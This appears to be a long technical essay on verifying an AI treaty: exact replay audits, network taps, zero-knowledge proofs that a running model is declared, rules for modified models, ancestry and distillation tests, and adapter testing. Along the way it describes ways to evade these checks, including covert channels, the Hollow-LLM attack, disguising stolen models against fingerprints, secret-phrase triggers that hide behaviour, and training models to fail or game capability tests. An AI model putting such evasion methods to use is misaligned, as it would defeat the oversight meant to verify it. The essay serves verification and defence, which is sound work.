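In Cankaya's design, the Prover fails the challenge outright if it can't produce the traffic behind a hash or produces traffic with a different hash. This strict rule makes sense because a state could otherwise blame any inconvenient gap in its records on a broken drive, and an honest state can protect itself by keeping backups. If the three trusted computers disagree, no result leaves the audit environment and the parties investigate why.

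If the traffic matches its hash but the replay gives a different answer, the cause is hard to determine. The Prover may have used another model, logged the wrong batch size or had a faulty chip. Auditors could start by repeating the replay with other batch sizes and software versions. If the Prover had only logged a setting incorrectly, a replay with the correct setting should reproduce the record exactly. If no plausible setting reproduced it, an undeclared model would become more likely, although a temporary hardware fault could also explain the mismatch.

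Auditors could also look for patterns in replay failures. Suppose one honest workload in 10,000 fails to replay for innocent reasons. A Verifier that makes 3,000 challenges a day would then see about 110 failures a year. If a state also used a forbidden model for one workload in 10,000, the number of failures would double, and the Verifier would notice. If it used the model for one in 100,000, the Verifier would see only about 11 extra failures, which is close to the normal variation from year to year. The Verifier would need to know the honest failure rate in advance, which is one reason Cankaya wants long testing before a treaty takes effect.

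False alarms would be a much bigger problem with statistical checks. Karvonen and colleagues measured their detection rates at a setting that wrongly flags 1% of honest samples. At that rate, 3,000 challenges would produce about 30 false alarms, compared with three genuine violations if 0.1% of workloads used an undeclared model. The Verifier could use a stricter setting, but each check would then need more tokens.

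The reader who criticised exact replay also raised this problem, arguing that a patient cheat could stay within the normal level of noise until the Verifier learned to ignore it. The reader was mainly criticising the AI "inspector agents" that Cankaya wants to use to judge whether someone used a permitted model for a forbidden purpose. The criticism applies less to checking which model ran, because an exact match leaves little to interpret.

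The Verifier could also abuse faults. It could make its computer in the audit environment give a wrong result, and the missing verdict would pass one bit of information to the outside. Over many audits, the Verifier could leak a secret this way. Cankaya proposes that the parties agree on a maximum number of faults and investigate if it is exceeded.

### Work that never crosses a tap

A state could avoid the taps by running an extra cable, so guards and cameras would have to watch the building. It could also send signals by radio or along the power lines. Cankaya thinks shielding, filters and jamming could bring such hidden channels below about a kilobit per second, but not to zero. At one kilobit per second, stealing a terabyte of weights would take about 250 years. But the same channel could carry nearly two million words of text a day, more than enough for a small team using a secret model.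 The team could hide its questions in ordinary requests, since Cankaya and colleagues don't try to stop hidden messages in what users send.

Cankaya suggests checking the chips' memory as a backup. The Verifier would request a random piece of the data a server supposedly holds and time the reply. Local memory responds in about 100 nanoseconds, while fetching the data from another server takes one or two microseconds. As far as he knows, nobody has shown that this works over a data centre's network.

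A Verifier could also fill a server's memory with random data to erase any hidden model, then let the operator reload only declared weights. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for the main memory of a group of servers and hours for their storage drives. Amodo Design, an engineering firm with a commercial interest in the verification tools it builds, has tried this on real hardware. In its first test, wiping one rack took about 24 hours and apparently left more than 100 terabytes untouched, enough to hide 100 copies of the one-terabyte model from the earlier example. The firm is also testing whether glass splitters can tap the fastest cables inside data centres, which carry traffic between chips during training.

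The electricity that a chip uses is another source of evidence. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) draws on measurements from an Nvidia H200 fitted with Amodo's current sensors. The recordings cover training, inference and work unrelated to AI, and some include training during a period declared as inference. Current readings don't depend on the operator's own logs, so they could help reveal hidden training. They would probably be much less useful for identifying a model, because two models of the same size and design do the same calculations with different numbers.

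## Zero-knowledge proofs that a running model is on the list

To replay a request, the Prover has to bring its weights and a customer's data into a sealed audit environment that its rival helped to build. With a zero-knowledge proof, it could keep both on its own systems. It would send the Verifier a file, and the Verifier could check on an ordinary computer that some model on the declared inventory gave the recorded answer, without learning which one.

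Until recently, zero-knowledge proofs were too slow to be practical for large models. *Sable* (Solberg, November 2026) describes a system that takes about a minute and a half on one graphics chip to prove that an answer came from a model with 32 billion weights. Anthropic released FlashProve, which handles a model with 400 billion weights, the same month. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify "AI pacing requirements". But both systems check an answer against one known model, and nobody seems to have built a proof that hides which listed model ran.

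### What the Prover has to prove

Suppose a state has published *R*, the root of a Merkle tree in which each leaf is a commitment to one model's weights. For a single request, it would prove that there exist weights *W*, a secret number *r* and a path such that

1. Commit(W, r) is a leaf under R, reached by that path, and
2. F(W, x, s) = y.

| Symbol | Meaning | Does the Verifier see it? |
|---|---|---|
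| R | Root of the declared inventory | Yes |
| x, y | The request and the answer | Yes, or only their hashes |
| s | Seed for the model's random choices | Yes |
| F | The exact calculation that turns weights, request and seed into an answer | Yes |
| W | The weights | No |
| r | The secret random number in the commitment | No |
| Path | The neighbouring hashes between the leaf and the root | No |

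Both lines must use the same *W*, or the state could satisfy the first with a permitted model and the second with a forbidden one.

Proving that "there exist" matching weights is also not enough. A commitment is far shorter than the weights, so countless sets of weights share each one, and for almost any answer, at least one of those sets would probably produce it. The proof must therefore show that the Prover actually has such a *W*. Because the commitment is binding, that *W* must be the set of weights the state committed to. *FlashProve-Next* (Song 2026), a design for commercial AI services, requires this stronger property, which cryptographers call knowledge soundness.

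If a treaty lets a state run any model on its list, the Verifier does not need to know which one produced a given output. Opening the leaf would let a rival see how often each model runs and when a new one replaces it. If the path is hidden, a proof for one listed model should look the same as a proof for any other.

In practice, *F* depends on the model's design, which FlashProve makes public. If only one listed model has 64 layers, a proof about a 64-layer model identifies it. The state could pad every model to the size of the largest, but then every proof would take as much computation as a proof for the largest model. Song aims to hide the number of layers and their width, though the prototype still reveals a model's rough dimensions.

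### Turning a model into equations

Proof systems work in a finite field, which here means whole numbers that wrap around at a prime *p*. Solberg uses p = 2<sup>31</sup> − 2<sup>24</sup> + 1, or about 2.1 billion. A model's weights are fractions, so the Prover first multiplies them by a fixed scale and rounds. At a scale of 100, the weight 0.374 becomes 37.

Multiplying two scaled numbers squares the scale, so the result needs rounding again, and the Prover has to prove each rounding. To show that 6,149 divided by 100 rounds down to 61, it supplies the remainder, 49, and proves that 6,149 = 100 × 61 + 49 and that the remainder lies between 0 and 99.

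A dishonest Prover could exploit wrapping. If *p* were 101, then 12 × 9 = 108 would wrap around to 7, and the Prover could claim that the product is 7. Solberg prevents this by proving that every value stays within limits, so that no calculation reaches *p*.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains that designers then treat a model's linear and non-linear steps differently. The linear steps are mostly matrix multiplications, where each entry of the result is a long sum. A protocol called sumcheck lets the Verifier check such a sum without adding it up.

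The Prover claims that a sum of 4,096 terms equals *v*. Because 4,096 is 2<sup>12</sup>, each term can have a label of 12 binary digits, and a polynomial in 12 variables can give the term for every label. The Prover sends a polynomial g(X), which should equal the sum over the other 11 digits when X replaces the first. The Verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = v, picks a random number *a*, and asks the Prover to justify g(a), which should be a sum of only 2,048 terms. After 12 rounds, one term is left.

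If *v* is false, the Prover has to send a false polynomial to pass the first check. Two different polynomials of degree two agree at no more than two points, so the resulting claim about g(a) is almost certainly false too, and the same reasoning applies in each round until the last. Solberg draws the random numbers from an enlarged field with about 2<sup>124</sup> elements, which makes the chance of a false claim passing negligible. A hash of the messages so far can replace the Verifier's random choices, so the Prover can write the whole proof alone.

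The last round leaves a claim about one value of the polynomial that runs through all the weights, at a random point. The Verifier doesn't have the weights, so the commitment must let the Prover open that single value, as polynomial commitments do. In hash-based versions, the Prover encodes the weights with an error-correcting code, which spreads any tampering over many positions, and builds a Merkle tree over the result. The Verifier then checks a few hundred random positions.

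The non-linear steps include exponentials and square roots, which are hard to express using only addition and multiplication. For these, the parties agree on a table of every possible input and its rounded output, and the Prover shows that each input-output pair it used is in the table. Solberg's table has 67 million rows, and a proof for 4,096 tokens requires about 108 billion lookups.

The resulting proof covers a whole-number version of the model, and the state must serve that version, because the original would often produce different words. In Solberg's tests on Wikipedia text, the whole-number version of a 32-billion-weight Qwen model produced the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. It scored 81.8% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against the original's 83.2%, and 88.0% on school mathematics problems, against 88.6%. These losses are modest but larger than those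 from ordinary 8-bit compression.

Song avoids the conversion by letting the state run its normal software and proving that randomly chosen steps stay within the limits of rounding error. But at the default settings, a provider could falsify just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. Lowering that share to 10% takes about 6.6 times as much proving work. A hostile state could still hide a great deal in 10% of its tokens, so the whole-number model seems safer for a treaty.

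### Why a file hash is expensive to prove

Reusing the SHA-256 hashes from the chip logs directly in the proof would take a very large number of equations. SHA-256 shifts and combines individual bits, but a finite field offers only addition and multiplication, so the Prover has to write out equations bit by bit. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, count about 7,500 equations for each 64-byte block. The one-terabyte model from the earlier example has 15.6 billion blocks, so hashing it would take roughly 10<sup>14</sup> equations, in addition to those needed to prove that the model was run.

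BLAKE3, a faster hash function, is still too slow. Solberg measured 2.8 microseconds to prove the equations for one block. At that rate, hashing a terabyte inside a proof would take at least 12 hours, and the state would have to repeat this for every answer. *NanoZK* (2026), which proves a model one layer at a time, keeps SHA-256 outside the proofs.

A state would therefore need two commitments to each model, a file hash for the chip logs and a polynomial commitment for the proofs, and would have to show once that both were made from the same weights. Otherwise it could prove its answers with a harmless model while its chips logged another. The parties could check the match in a sealed audit environment, where they could also repeat the conversion to whole numbers, which Solberg's software performs the same way every time.

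The hidden path adds little to the proof. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put a 30-level path at about 1,500 equations with the proof-friendly hash function Poseidon.

### Measured costs

In 2024, a system called ZKML took about an hour to prove one run of a GPT-2 model with 81 million weights. zkLLM, from the same year, proved a run of a model with 13 billion weights in just over 13 minutes. Karvonen and colleagues repeat an extrapolation that zkLLM would need about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer, but this assumes a separate proof for each token. A language model can process a finished text in one pass and give its prediction at every position, so one proof can cover the whole answer.

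The table draws on Solberg, Song, and Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. The zkLLM checking time comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, which ran zkLLM on a smaller model. The hardware varies, so small differences between the figures mean little.

| System | Weights in the model | Text covered | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time |
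|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML (2024) | 81 million | One run | 3,652 s | – | – |
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | 2,048 tokens | 803 s | Under 0.2 MB | 2.4 s (7 billion weights) |
| zkGPT (2025) | 124 million | One run | 21.8 s | – | – |
| DeepProve (2026) | 270 million | Whole answers | At least 0.7 s per token | – | 1–3.7 s |
| Attestable (2026) | 31 billion | Up to 16,000 tokens | 0.019 s per token | 5–8 MB | – |
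| FlashProve (2026) | 400 billion, 16 billion used per token | 24 prompts of 1,024 tokens | 223 s | 19 MB per prompt | – |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 141 MB | 19 s |
| FlashProve-Next (2026) | 0.6 billion | Random pieces of one answer | 450 s | 8 MB | 11 s |

Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per weight and token, though part of the gain comes from a newer chip. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the startup Attestable labels its figures alpha results.

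The two fastest systems with published designs each lack something a treaty would need. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof checks only one token, and it has been measured only on prompts shorter than the hospital's 6,000 tokens. Sable covers whole answers of up to 16,384 tokens, including the random choices, but it isn't zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that proofs of this kind would reveal secret weights after about 20,000 uses. A Verifier making 3,000 challenges a day would reach that number within a week.

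Both systems rely on hash functions and error-correcting codes. zkLLM relies on elliptic curves, which the weaknesses announced in December 2026 may affect. FlashProve's developers used the proof checker Lean to prove its protocol sound. They tested the programs that carry out the protocol but did not prove them correct, so a bug in those programs could still let a state forge a proof.

### Proving every answer or a sample

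Producing a proof still takes much more computation than producing the answer. Solberg puts it at 41 to 50 times as much for the 32-billion-weight model, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives 70 to 95 times for FlashProve. A state that proved every answer would need dozens of proving chips for each chip that serves users.

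At public rental prices, Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents. At that price, proving all 17 billion requests that Cankaya's example fleet answers each day would cost about $1.1 billion. Proving 3,000 random requests would cost $192 and give a 95% chance of catching an undeclared model that handles 0.1% of requests. If costs grow in proportion to the number of weights, the same sample from a 500-billion-weight model would cost around $3,000 a day. Checking 3,000 of Sable's proofs would take one processor core about 16 hours.

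The state could save more by proving several requests together, since part of the work concerns the weights and doesn't depend on the text. Xia and colleagues found that, in proofs of fine-tuning, the work needed to open fixed weights barely changed between 64 and 2,048 tokens. In tests on small models, *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) found that eight times as much text took only 1.8 times as long to prove. Sable proves four texts of 4,096 tokens in 253 seconds, compared with 370 seconds for four separate proofs.

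For sampling to work, the state must commit to its answers before it learns which ones the Verifier will pick. Song's software does this by recording and hashing intermediate results as the model runs, which reduced speed by 1–13% in tests on a model with 4 billion weights. Song suggests proving 1% of answers. Even that would double the total computation, because proving an answer takes about 103 times as much computation as producing it.

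*Towards Verifiable AI* describes a check that needs much less computation, in which the Prover reveals the calculations along a few random paths through the model. This takes milliseconds, but it exposes some of the model's internal values and proves only that a substantially different model would probably have failed.

With a sample of 3,000, the proofs would cost almost nothing by a state's standards. The main expense would be running the provable version of the model for all 17 billion requests, which the state would have to do because any of them might be in the sample.

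### Proofs of training

Training is harder to prove than inference because each step also works backwards through the model to adjust the weights. VeriLoRA, which Xia and colleagues include in their survey, proves one step of fine-tuning for models of up to 13 billion weights in two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step takes. It proves the training of only a small adapter, while the base model stays fixed. At that ratio, proving a million-step run would take as long as 1,000 runs. Proving ten random steps would add only 1% to the run's time, but would have only about a 10% chance of exposing a lie about 1% of the steps.

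Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that proofs could nevertheless cover the training of frontier models. They wrote in June 2026 that earlier systems had stalled at models with around 13 billion weights. FlashProve and Sable have since handled larger models for inference, but not for training.

In their design, the state commits to its data, starting weights and training procedure, then hashes intermediate results at every step while taps record the traffic between machines. When the Verifier picks a step, the state repeats it on ordinary chips and proves that 4,605 randomly chosen results are correct. If at least 1% of the results were wrong, the chance of missing them all would be about 10<sup>−20</sup>. If only one in 10,000 were wrong, the Verifier would catch an error 37% of the time.

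The proofs would check the chips' actual floating-point arithmetic, using about 90 equations for each multiplication and addition, so the state wouldn't have to train a whole-number model. For a 405-billion-weight model with a $100 million budget, the paper estimates an added training cost of 2–10%. Baker and colleagues had reported an estimate of about 500,000 times the cost of training.

Most of the 2–10% comes from making training exactly repeatable. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues base that part on tests with a 7-billion-weight model on eight H100s, where the slowdown was 1.6–8.2%. Nobody has measured the whole system. The estimate also leaves out the common practice of splitting each layer's calculations among chips, for which existing repeatable settings cut communication speed by 64–89%.

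According to the paper, a working demonstration will take about three years, and 13 problems remain open. The riskiest is a zero-knowledge proof of the backward calculation for a model with at least a million weights, which according to the paper has never been demonstrated. (VeriLoRA's proofs of adapters use whole-number arithmetic.) The design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training across several data centres, so it would leave out much of what frontier developers now do.

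### From a proof to a machine

Even a perfect proof covers only the computation the Prover chose to prove. Song writes that the statement being proved is "not about which GPU executed what". A state could run a permitted model on a few chips in another city, produce valid proofs, and use the data centre its rival is worried about for something else. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues warn of the same problem in training, where a state could invent consistent records for "phantom computations" if nobody else had witnessed the run.

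Network taps could supply the witness. The Verifier would get hashes of *x* and *y* from the tap, and the state would prove that a listed model turned the request behind the first hash into the answer behind the second. With formatting, the hospital's report and summary come to roughly 150 kilobytes of traffic, or about 2,300 SHA-256 blocks. Proving those hashes would add around 18 million equations, a tiny addition to a proof with 108 billion table lookups. The state could no longer pick a convenient example, and the Verifier would never see the hospital's data.

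Like a replay, such a proof couldn't rule out secret work on the same chips. A Verifier might look for that work by adding up the computation the declared models require and comparing it with what the chips could have done. Song describes an attack, Hollow-LLM, that would defeat this method. A state could declare a huge model whose weights are mostly zeros or follow a simple pattern, so that its answers take far less computation than its size suggests. Every proof about the hollow model would be valid, and the state could use the spare chip time to run a forbidden model.

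## Fine-tuned, distilled and slightly changed copies

Comparing a running model with a declared inventory works only if nobody has changed the model since the state declared it, and developers often change their models. In bfloat16, the value closest to 0.1 is about 0.1001, and the next value up is about 0.1006. If an operator changes one weight from the first value to the second in a 500-billion-weight model, no user will notice, but the model's hash will no longer match the declared one. A matching hash can therefore confirm that a system is running exactly the declared file, but a mismatch doesn't show that it is running a different model.

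A state could hide a stolen model from a search of its inventory by altering a single weight. Every routine update by an honest state also looks like an undeclared model. A treaty therefore needs a rule for when a changed model counts as new, and no published proposal seems to have settled on one.

### What each kind of change does

A derivative is a model made from another model. Many derivatives are made by converting the weights to a smaller number format, which saves memory. The conversion rewrites the whole file but barely changes the model. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) compared the 16-bit version of the model Mistral-7B with a copy compressed to about 4 bits per weight, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The copy scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model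 of the same shape.

An operator can also change the file without changing the model's answers. Each layer has thousands of hidden units, which each calculate one intermediate number, and their order doesn't matter as long as the weights attached to them move too. In *REEF*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) reordered the units in three models. Direct comparison of the weights then gave a similarity of zero between each model and its reordered copy.

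Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new data, which can add a skill or remove a safeguard. Many developers fine-tune by training an adapter and leaving the base model's weights unchanged. Suppose one table in the base model has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, or 64 million weights. LoRA, a common kind of adapter, represents the change to that table as the product of an 8,000 × 8 table and an 8 × 8,000 table, which together have 128,000 weights, or 0.2% as many. The base model keeps its declared hash if the operator stores the adapter in a separate file, but the hash changes if the operator adds the adapter into the base model's weights.

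Developers also merge models by averaging their weights, and prune them by removing weights. In distillation, they train a "student" model on the answers of a "teacher". The student can start from random weights and share none with its teacher, yet acquire much of the teacher's ability.

The similarity scores below come from *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026), which tested language models with about 30 million weights. Identical models score 1. Every change in the table produces a new hash.

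| Change | Average similarity in weights | Behaviour and capability |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion to 8 or 6 bits | 0.999 | Almost the same |
| Reordering hidden units | Unaffected | The same |
| Adding a LoRA adapter into the base | 0.998 | May gain a skill or lose a safeguard |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 0.980 | May gain a skill or lose a safeguard |
| Pruning 30–70% of weights | 0.937 | Usually weaker |
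| Merging | Depends on the proportions | A mixture of the parents |
| Distillation into a new model | 0.002 | May closely resemble the teacher |
| None (independent models) | 0.003 | Unrelated, though possibly similar |

A high score is weak evidence of safety. Thakur and Khoury also compared the public model Llama 2 with its chat version, which Meta trained to refuse dangerous requests, and got 0.995. A state that reversed such training might produce an equally small change. CodeLlama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 on about 500 billion more tokens, scored only 0.336.

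### Rules for what counts as new

The simplest rule treats every new hash as a new model. It needs no judgement and covers distilled models automatically, but it makes the list very long and may require a very large number of tests. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls for the tested weights to be the same as the deployed ones, so on a strict reading even a change of number format would require a new test. The rule can also be too lenient, because a hash doesn't show whether a change was a trivial correction or the removal of a safeguard, and inspectors could easily overlook a dangerous change among thousands of entries.

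A state could instead declare a base model and record each modification, with evidence that the modification turns the base into the new model. For a format conversion, a merge or a reordering, computers in a sealed audit environment could repeat the calculation and compare hashes. Fine-tuning would need either a training transcript that the Verifier could partly replay or a zero-knowledge proof, and both take a lot of computation. An honest developer who had lost the records would have to declare the result as a new model. The records would show how a state made a model but not what the model can do, so a state could fully document a dangerous modification. A developer might also list the teacher model's answers as ordinary text in a distilled model's transcript.

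A treaty could instead permit any change within a set distance of the base,

‖W − W′‖ ≤ ε,

where W holds the base's weights and W′ the new ones. This is cheap to check, but a harmless reordering would exceed almost any limit, while removing safeguards might stay well within it. The parties would also have to measure every version from the same tested base. If they measured each weekly update from the previous week's model, a year of permitted updates could move the model up to 52ε from the one they tested.

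The parties could also count two models as the same if they answer a set of questions in nearly the same way. A reordered model would pass, but some honest conversions might not. Solberg's whole-number version of a Qwen model chose a different next token from the original about one time in seven. A limit loose enough to accept that conversion would also accept many other changes. A state could also train a model to behave like the declared one unless a request contained a secret phrase, which the Verifier would be very unlikely to guess.

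The best default seems to be for a state to declare a base model and record the modifications made to it, as long as a model counts as new when the state can't demonstrate its derivation. A model's distance from the base and its behaviour would still help in deciding which modifications to examine first.

### Ancestry tests that use the weights

A state will sometimes deny that one model came from another. In July 2025, an anonymous group reported that Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE closely resembled Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. It measured how widely the weights varied in each layer and found a correlation of 0.927 between the two models' patterns, compared with about 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's. The analysis disappeared from the internet, and Bin Adil and Aamir write that no neutral party could repeat it. An accusation like this could wreck an agreement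 between rival states. Both sides could at least run the same test on the same weights in a sealed audit environment.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test with a known false-positive rate. Because training starts from random weights, hidden unit 1 in one model would resemble hidden unit 1 in an independently trained model only by chance, but it usually does resemble hidden unit 1 in a fine-tuned copy. The test shuffles one model's hidden units 99 times, then compares the original and each shuffled version with the other model. If the models are independent, the original has a 1% chance of being the most similar of the 100.

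A faster version matches each hidden unit with its closest counterpart in the other model and checks whether the matched units are in the same order in both models. Zhu and colleagues tried it on all 210 pairs of 21 public models. It identified all 69 related pairs, including some with a model fine-tuned on 750 billion tokens. The probability of independent models producing such a strong result was below 10<sup>−307</sup>.

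The error rate holds regardless of what the second model's owner has done, but only if the first model's owner trained that model in an ordinary way. An accused state might not accept its accuser's word for that. A thief can also defeat this test by reordering the stolen model's hidden units after fine-tuning.

Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a more robust test. In many language models, two tables of weights in the same layer share their hidden units, so reordering one table requires reordering the other in the same way. The test matches the two models' units using each table separately, then checks whether the two matchings agree. It has no guaranteed error rate, but its results on the 141 independent pairs were distributed roughly as chance would predict. It still detected a Llama 2 derivative after the researchers had replaced any one of its 32 main sets of layer weights with a set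 trained from scratch. It also works on models of different sizes, and it identified the layers that Meta had reused from Llama 3.1-8B in the smaller Llama 3.2-3B.

Thakur and Khoury avoid the ordering problem with algebra. In each block of a model, they multiply the table of weights that leads into the hidden units by the table that leads out:

M = W<sub>out</sub> W<sub>in</sub>

Reordering the hidden units changes both tables but not M. Training gives M a component that even unrelated models share, so Thakur and Khoury subtract it. They then compute the cosine similarity between the remainders of each pair of corresponding blocks and average it across the model.

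The test classes a model as related to a reference model if their score is higher than the reference model's score with any of *n* independently trained models. This guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most 1/(n + 1). Only seven independent models were available for Llama 2, so the guaranteed limit is 12.5%. The measured gap was far more reassuring, since the three known descendants scored at least 0.336 and the seven unrelated models at most 0.0004. But the test requires models with the same depth and width, and a Verifier might have no independent models that match a secret design.

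Bin Adil and Aamir can estimate how much each parent contributed to a merged model, as well as identify the parents. If a merge is 60% one model and 40% another, nearly every weight is close to the 60:40 average of the parents' weights at the same position. Their software reads weights from the same positions in all the models and finds the best-fitting proportions that add up to one. For one public merge, the estimates came within 0.011 of the published proportions. The method needs the right candidate parents, and very small contributions are hard to detect. *SELF* (2025) reports that every method in its comparison missed a model containing only a small share of another's weights.

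### How reliable the tests are

Published results conflict, partly because researchers test their methods on different models. *HuRef* found that the overall direction of a model's weights changes little during later training. Zhang and colleagues measured the same property and got a similarity of only 0.025 for a model fine-tuned on 1.8 billion tokens. Their method, REEF, compares the intermediate numbers that two models calculate from the same text. It gave a similarity of 0.996 for a model fine-tuned on 700 billion tokens, and an average of 0.24 for unrelated models.

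Later work was less favourable to REEF. *FNF* (2026) found that REEF's measure also gave high scores to clearly unrelated models. *SELF* compared methods on a shared benchmark of 65 models, with each method set to wrongly flag 1% of unrelated pairs. REEF caught 62.7% of related pairs, a measure from *HuRef* caught 88.8%, and *SELF*'s own method caught 97.9%. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that REEF's scores varied considerably among pruned models, while those of the paper's own method remained stable.

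A false-alarm rate of 1% would be far too high for a treaty. If two states each declared 50 models and compared each of one state's models with each of the other's, they would make 2,500 comparisons and get about 25 false accusations. Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation worse than a missed relationship, so their software often declines to give a verdict. On 15 public models with documented origins, it named the right parent in all 13 cases where there was one to find and made no false accusations, but that is a small sample.

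Deliberate disguise is harder to assess. Zhang and colleagues tried to train a model to evade REEF and found that this ruined the model. Thakur and Khoury had more success attacking their own test. On a small network, lowering the score to the detection threshold reduced performance by only 1.5%, while lowering it reliably below the threshold reduced performance by 12%. A state might well accept a 1.5% loss to hide a stolen model. Bin Adil and Aamir point out that attackers have defeated fingerprints that researchers had considered robust. They recommend combining several tests, so that a disguised model has to evade all of them.

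Even a perfect ancestry test couldn't establish that a model is permitted. Zhu and colleagues could still recognise the ancestry of Llemma after its developers had fine-tuned it on 750 billion tokens to do mathematics. A state could also start from a permitted base, train it into something far more capable, and truthfully report that the two were related. The tests are more useful for investigating theft or tracing the origin of a model with an unlisted hash. They can't show which of two related models came first, but a chain of dated declarations could show which state committed to its model first.

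### Tests that use only the outputs

A Verifier can query a rival's public AI service without asking for its weights. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) give a suspect model and its possible parent the same random prompts and count how often both produce the same next token. Because even unrelated models sometimes match, they also count how often the suspect matches other "control" models. The test reports a parent only if the suspect matches it significantly more often than it matches any control.

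On two collections totalling more than 600 public models, Nikolić and colleagues found 80–90% of the derivatives using 3,000 prompts per model, and 90–95% of the parents the test identified were correct. Using more prompts found more derivatives but also produced more false alarms, because the test began to detect similarities between models that had only been trained on similar data. When the test used only four control models, chosen at random from the more varied collection, fewer than 10% of the reported relationships were real.

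The models had at most 4 billion weights, and none of their developers was trying to defeat the test. *Stemma* (2026), which also needs only text from the suspect model, assumes that nobody has adapted the model to evade its test. That assumption is reasonable for most public models but not for the models of a state hiding a violation.

Some developers plant secret questions and answers in a model so they can recognise copies later. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) tested two such methods on 48 derived models, and the planted answers came out only 52% and 58% of the time. Three methods that examined the models' internals identified the correct base model every time. This is a good reason for treaty verification to test models inside a sealed audit environment whenever the state will allow it.

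### Finding a distilled model's teacher

Zhu et al. and Thakur and Khoury both count a student model trained from new random weights as independent of its teacher. To detect distillation, researchers look for traces of the teacher in the student's output.

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare the student with an earlier checkpoint of the same model. They give both models answers written by each possible teacher and calculate

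score = log p<sub>student</sub>(answer) − log p<sub>earlier</sub>(answer),

averaged over the tokens. A positive score means that later training made that teacher's answers more probable. The teacher with the highest average score is the most likely source.

Rawat and colleagues distilled 24 student models and kept the 19 that outperformed their starting models. Their method, which uses an earlier checkpoint of the student, identified the correct teacher from four candidates for all 19. Identifications based on the student's probabilities alone were at or near chance for one teacher and always wrong for the other two. A declared inventory could help greatly, because a state that had committed to every checkpoint could be asked to produce the earlier one. But each student in the experiments had only one teacher, whereas a developer can combine answers from several.

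*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that requires only the models' current answers. The method looks for recurring sentence patterns, and it consistently identified the teachers of public models even after further training, including reinforcement learning. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) describes a method that uses the student's weights but requires neither the teacher's weights nor the training data.

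These methods could support a rule against distilling restricted models, provided the Verifier knew which teachers to suspect. An undeclared teacher would probably not be among the candidates. A distilled model has its own weights, so it would need its own inventory entry and capability tests whatever its origin.

### One base model and a thousand adapters

Suppose a company declares one base model and serves 1,000 customers, each with its own adapter. Every week it updates the base and retrains all the adapters to fit. In a year it produces 52 versions of the base and 52,000 adapters, or 52,052 inventory entries. That is more than twice the number of notifications exchanged in New START's first ten years.

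| Rule | New entries in a year | What the Verifier has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Every change is new | 52,052 | Every model in full |
| Base plus recorded modification | 52,052 | 52 versions of the base in full, and a sample of adapters |
| Permitted distance | As few as 1 | 52,052 distances, with full tests for models over the limit |
| Same behaviour | As few as 1 | 52,052 sets of answers |

Listing the entries would be easy. A Merkle tree with 16 levels can hold 65,536 of them, and a proof that one entry is on the list would take 512 bytes. Storage depends much more on whether the rule calls for merged models or separate adapters. If the company merged each adapter into the base model and kept every resulting model for audits, it would need about 52 petabytes. If it kept the adapters in separate files of about 2 gigabytes each, it would need only 156 terabytes, including all 52 versions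 of the base model.

Testing would be the main burden. If a full set of capability tests took one server a day, testing all 52,052 models would take about 143 servers a full year. Under the strictest rule, serving each model in two number formats would double the testing.

With recorded modifications, the Verifier could test each new version of the base in full and test a random sample of adapters. It would have to test each sampled adapter together with its base, because an adapter does nothing alone. Suppose one customer's adapter removes the safeguards and stays in use all year, so that 52 of the 52,000 adapters are dangerous. A random 1% sample would have about a 41% chance of including at least one of them. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 2,900 tests. If the customer used the dangerous adapter for only one week, the Verifier would have to test 95% of all the adapters to have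 a 95% chance of including it.

A short check of every adapter would therefore be a sensible addition. Sending each one 200 dangerous requests would take 10.4 million requests a year, which Cankaya's example fleet of 200,000 chips could answer in about a minute. The check should catch an adapter that removes safeguards openly, but not one that removes them only after receiving a secret phrase.

The company could also load several adapters at once. Two adapters that are harmless separately might be harmful together, and a thousand adapters form 499,500 possible pairs. Testing every pair each week would be infeasible, so a treaty would have to ban such combinations or require the company to declare each one before using it.

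## Testing a declared model against capability limits without seeing its weights

A state that declares 52 new versions of a base model in a year also has to show that each one is permitted, perhaps by having it pass the standard tests in Cankaya's sample rules. Suppose a treaty permits only models that can complete at most 20% of a certain kind of cyberattack exercise, and the Verifier has written 1,000 exercises to check this. State A won't share its weights, and the Verifier won't share its exercises because A could then train its models to fail them on purpose. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for devices that would oversee AI chips, adds that a developer who knew the tests could train a model to behave safely only on those tests.

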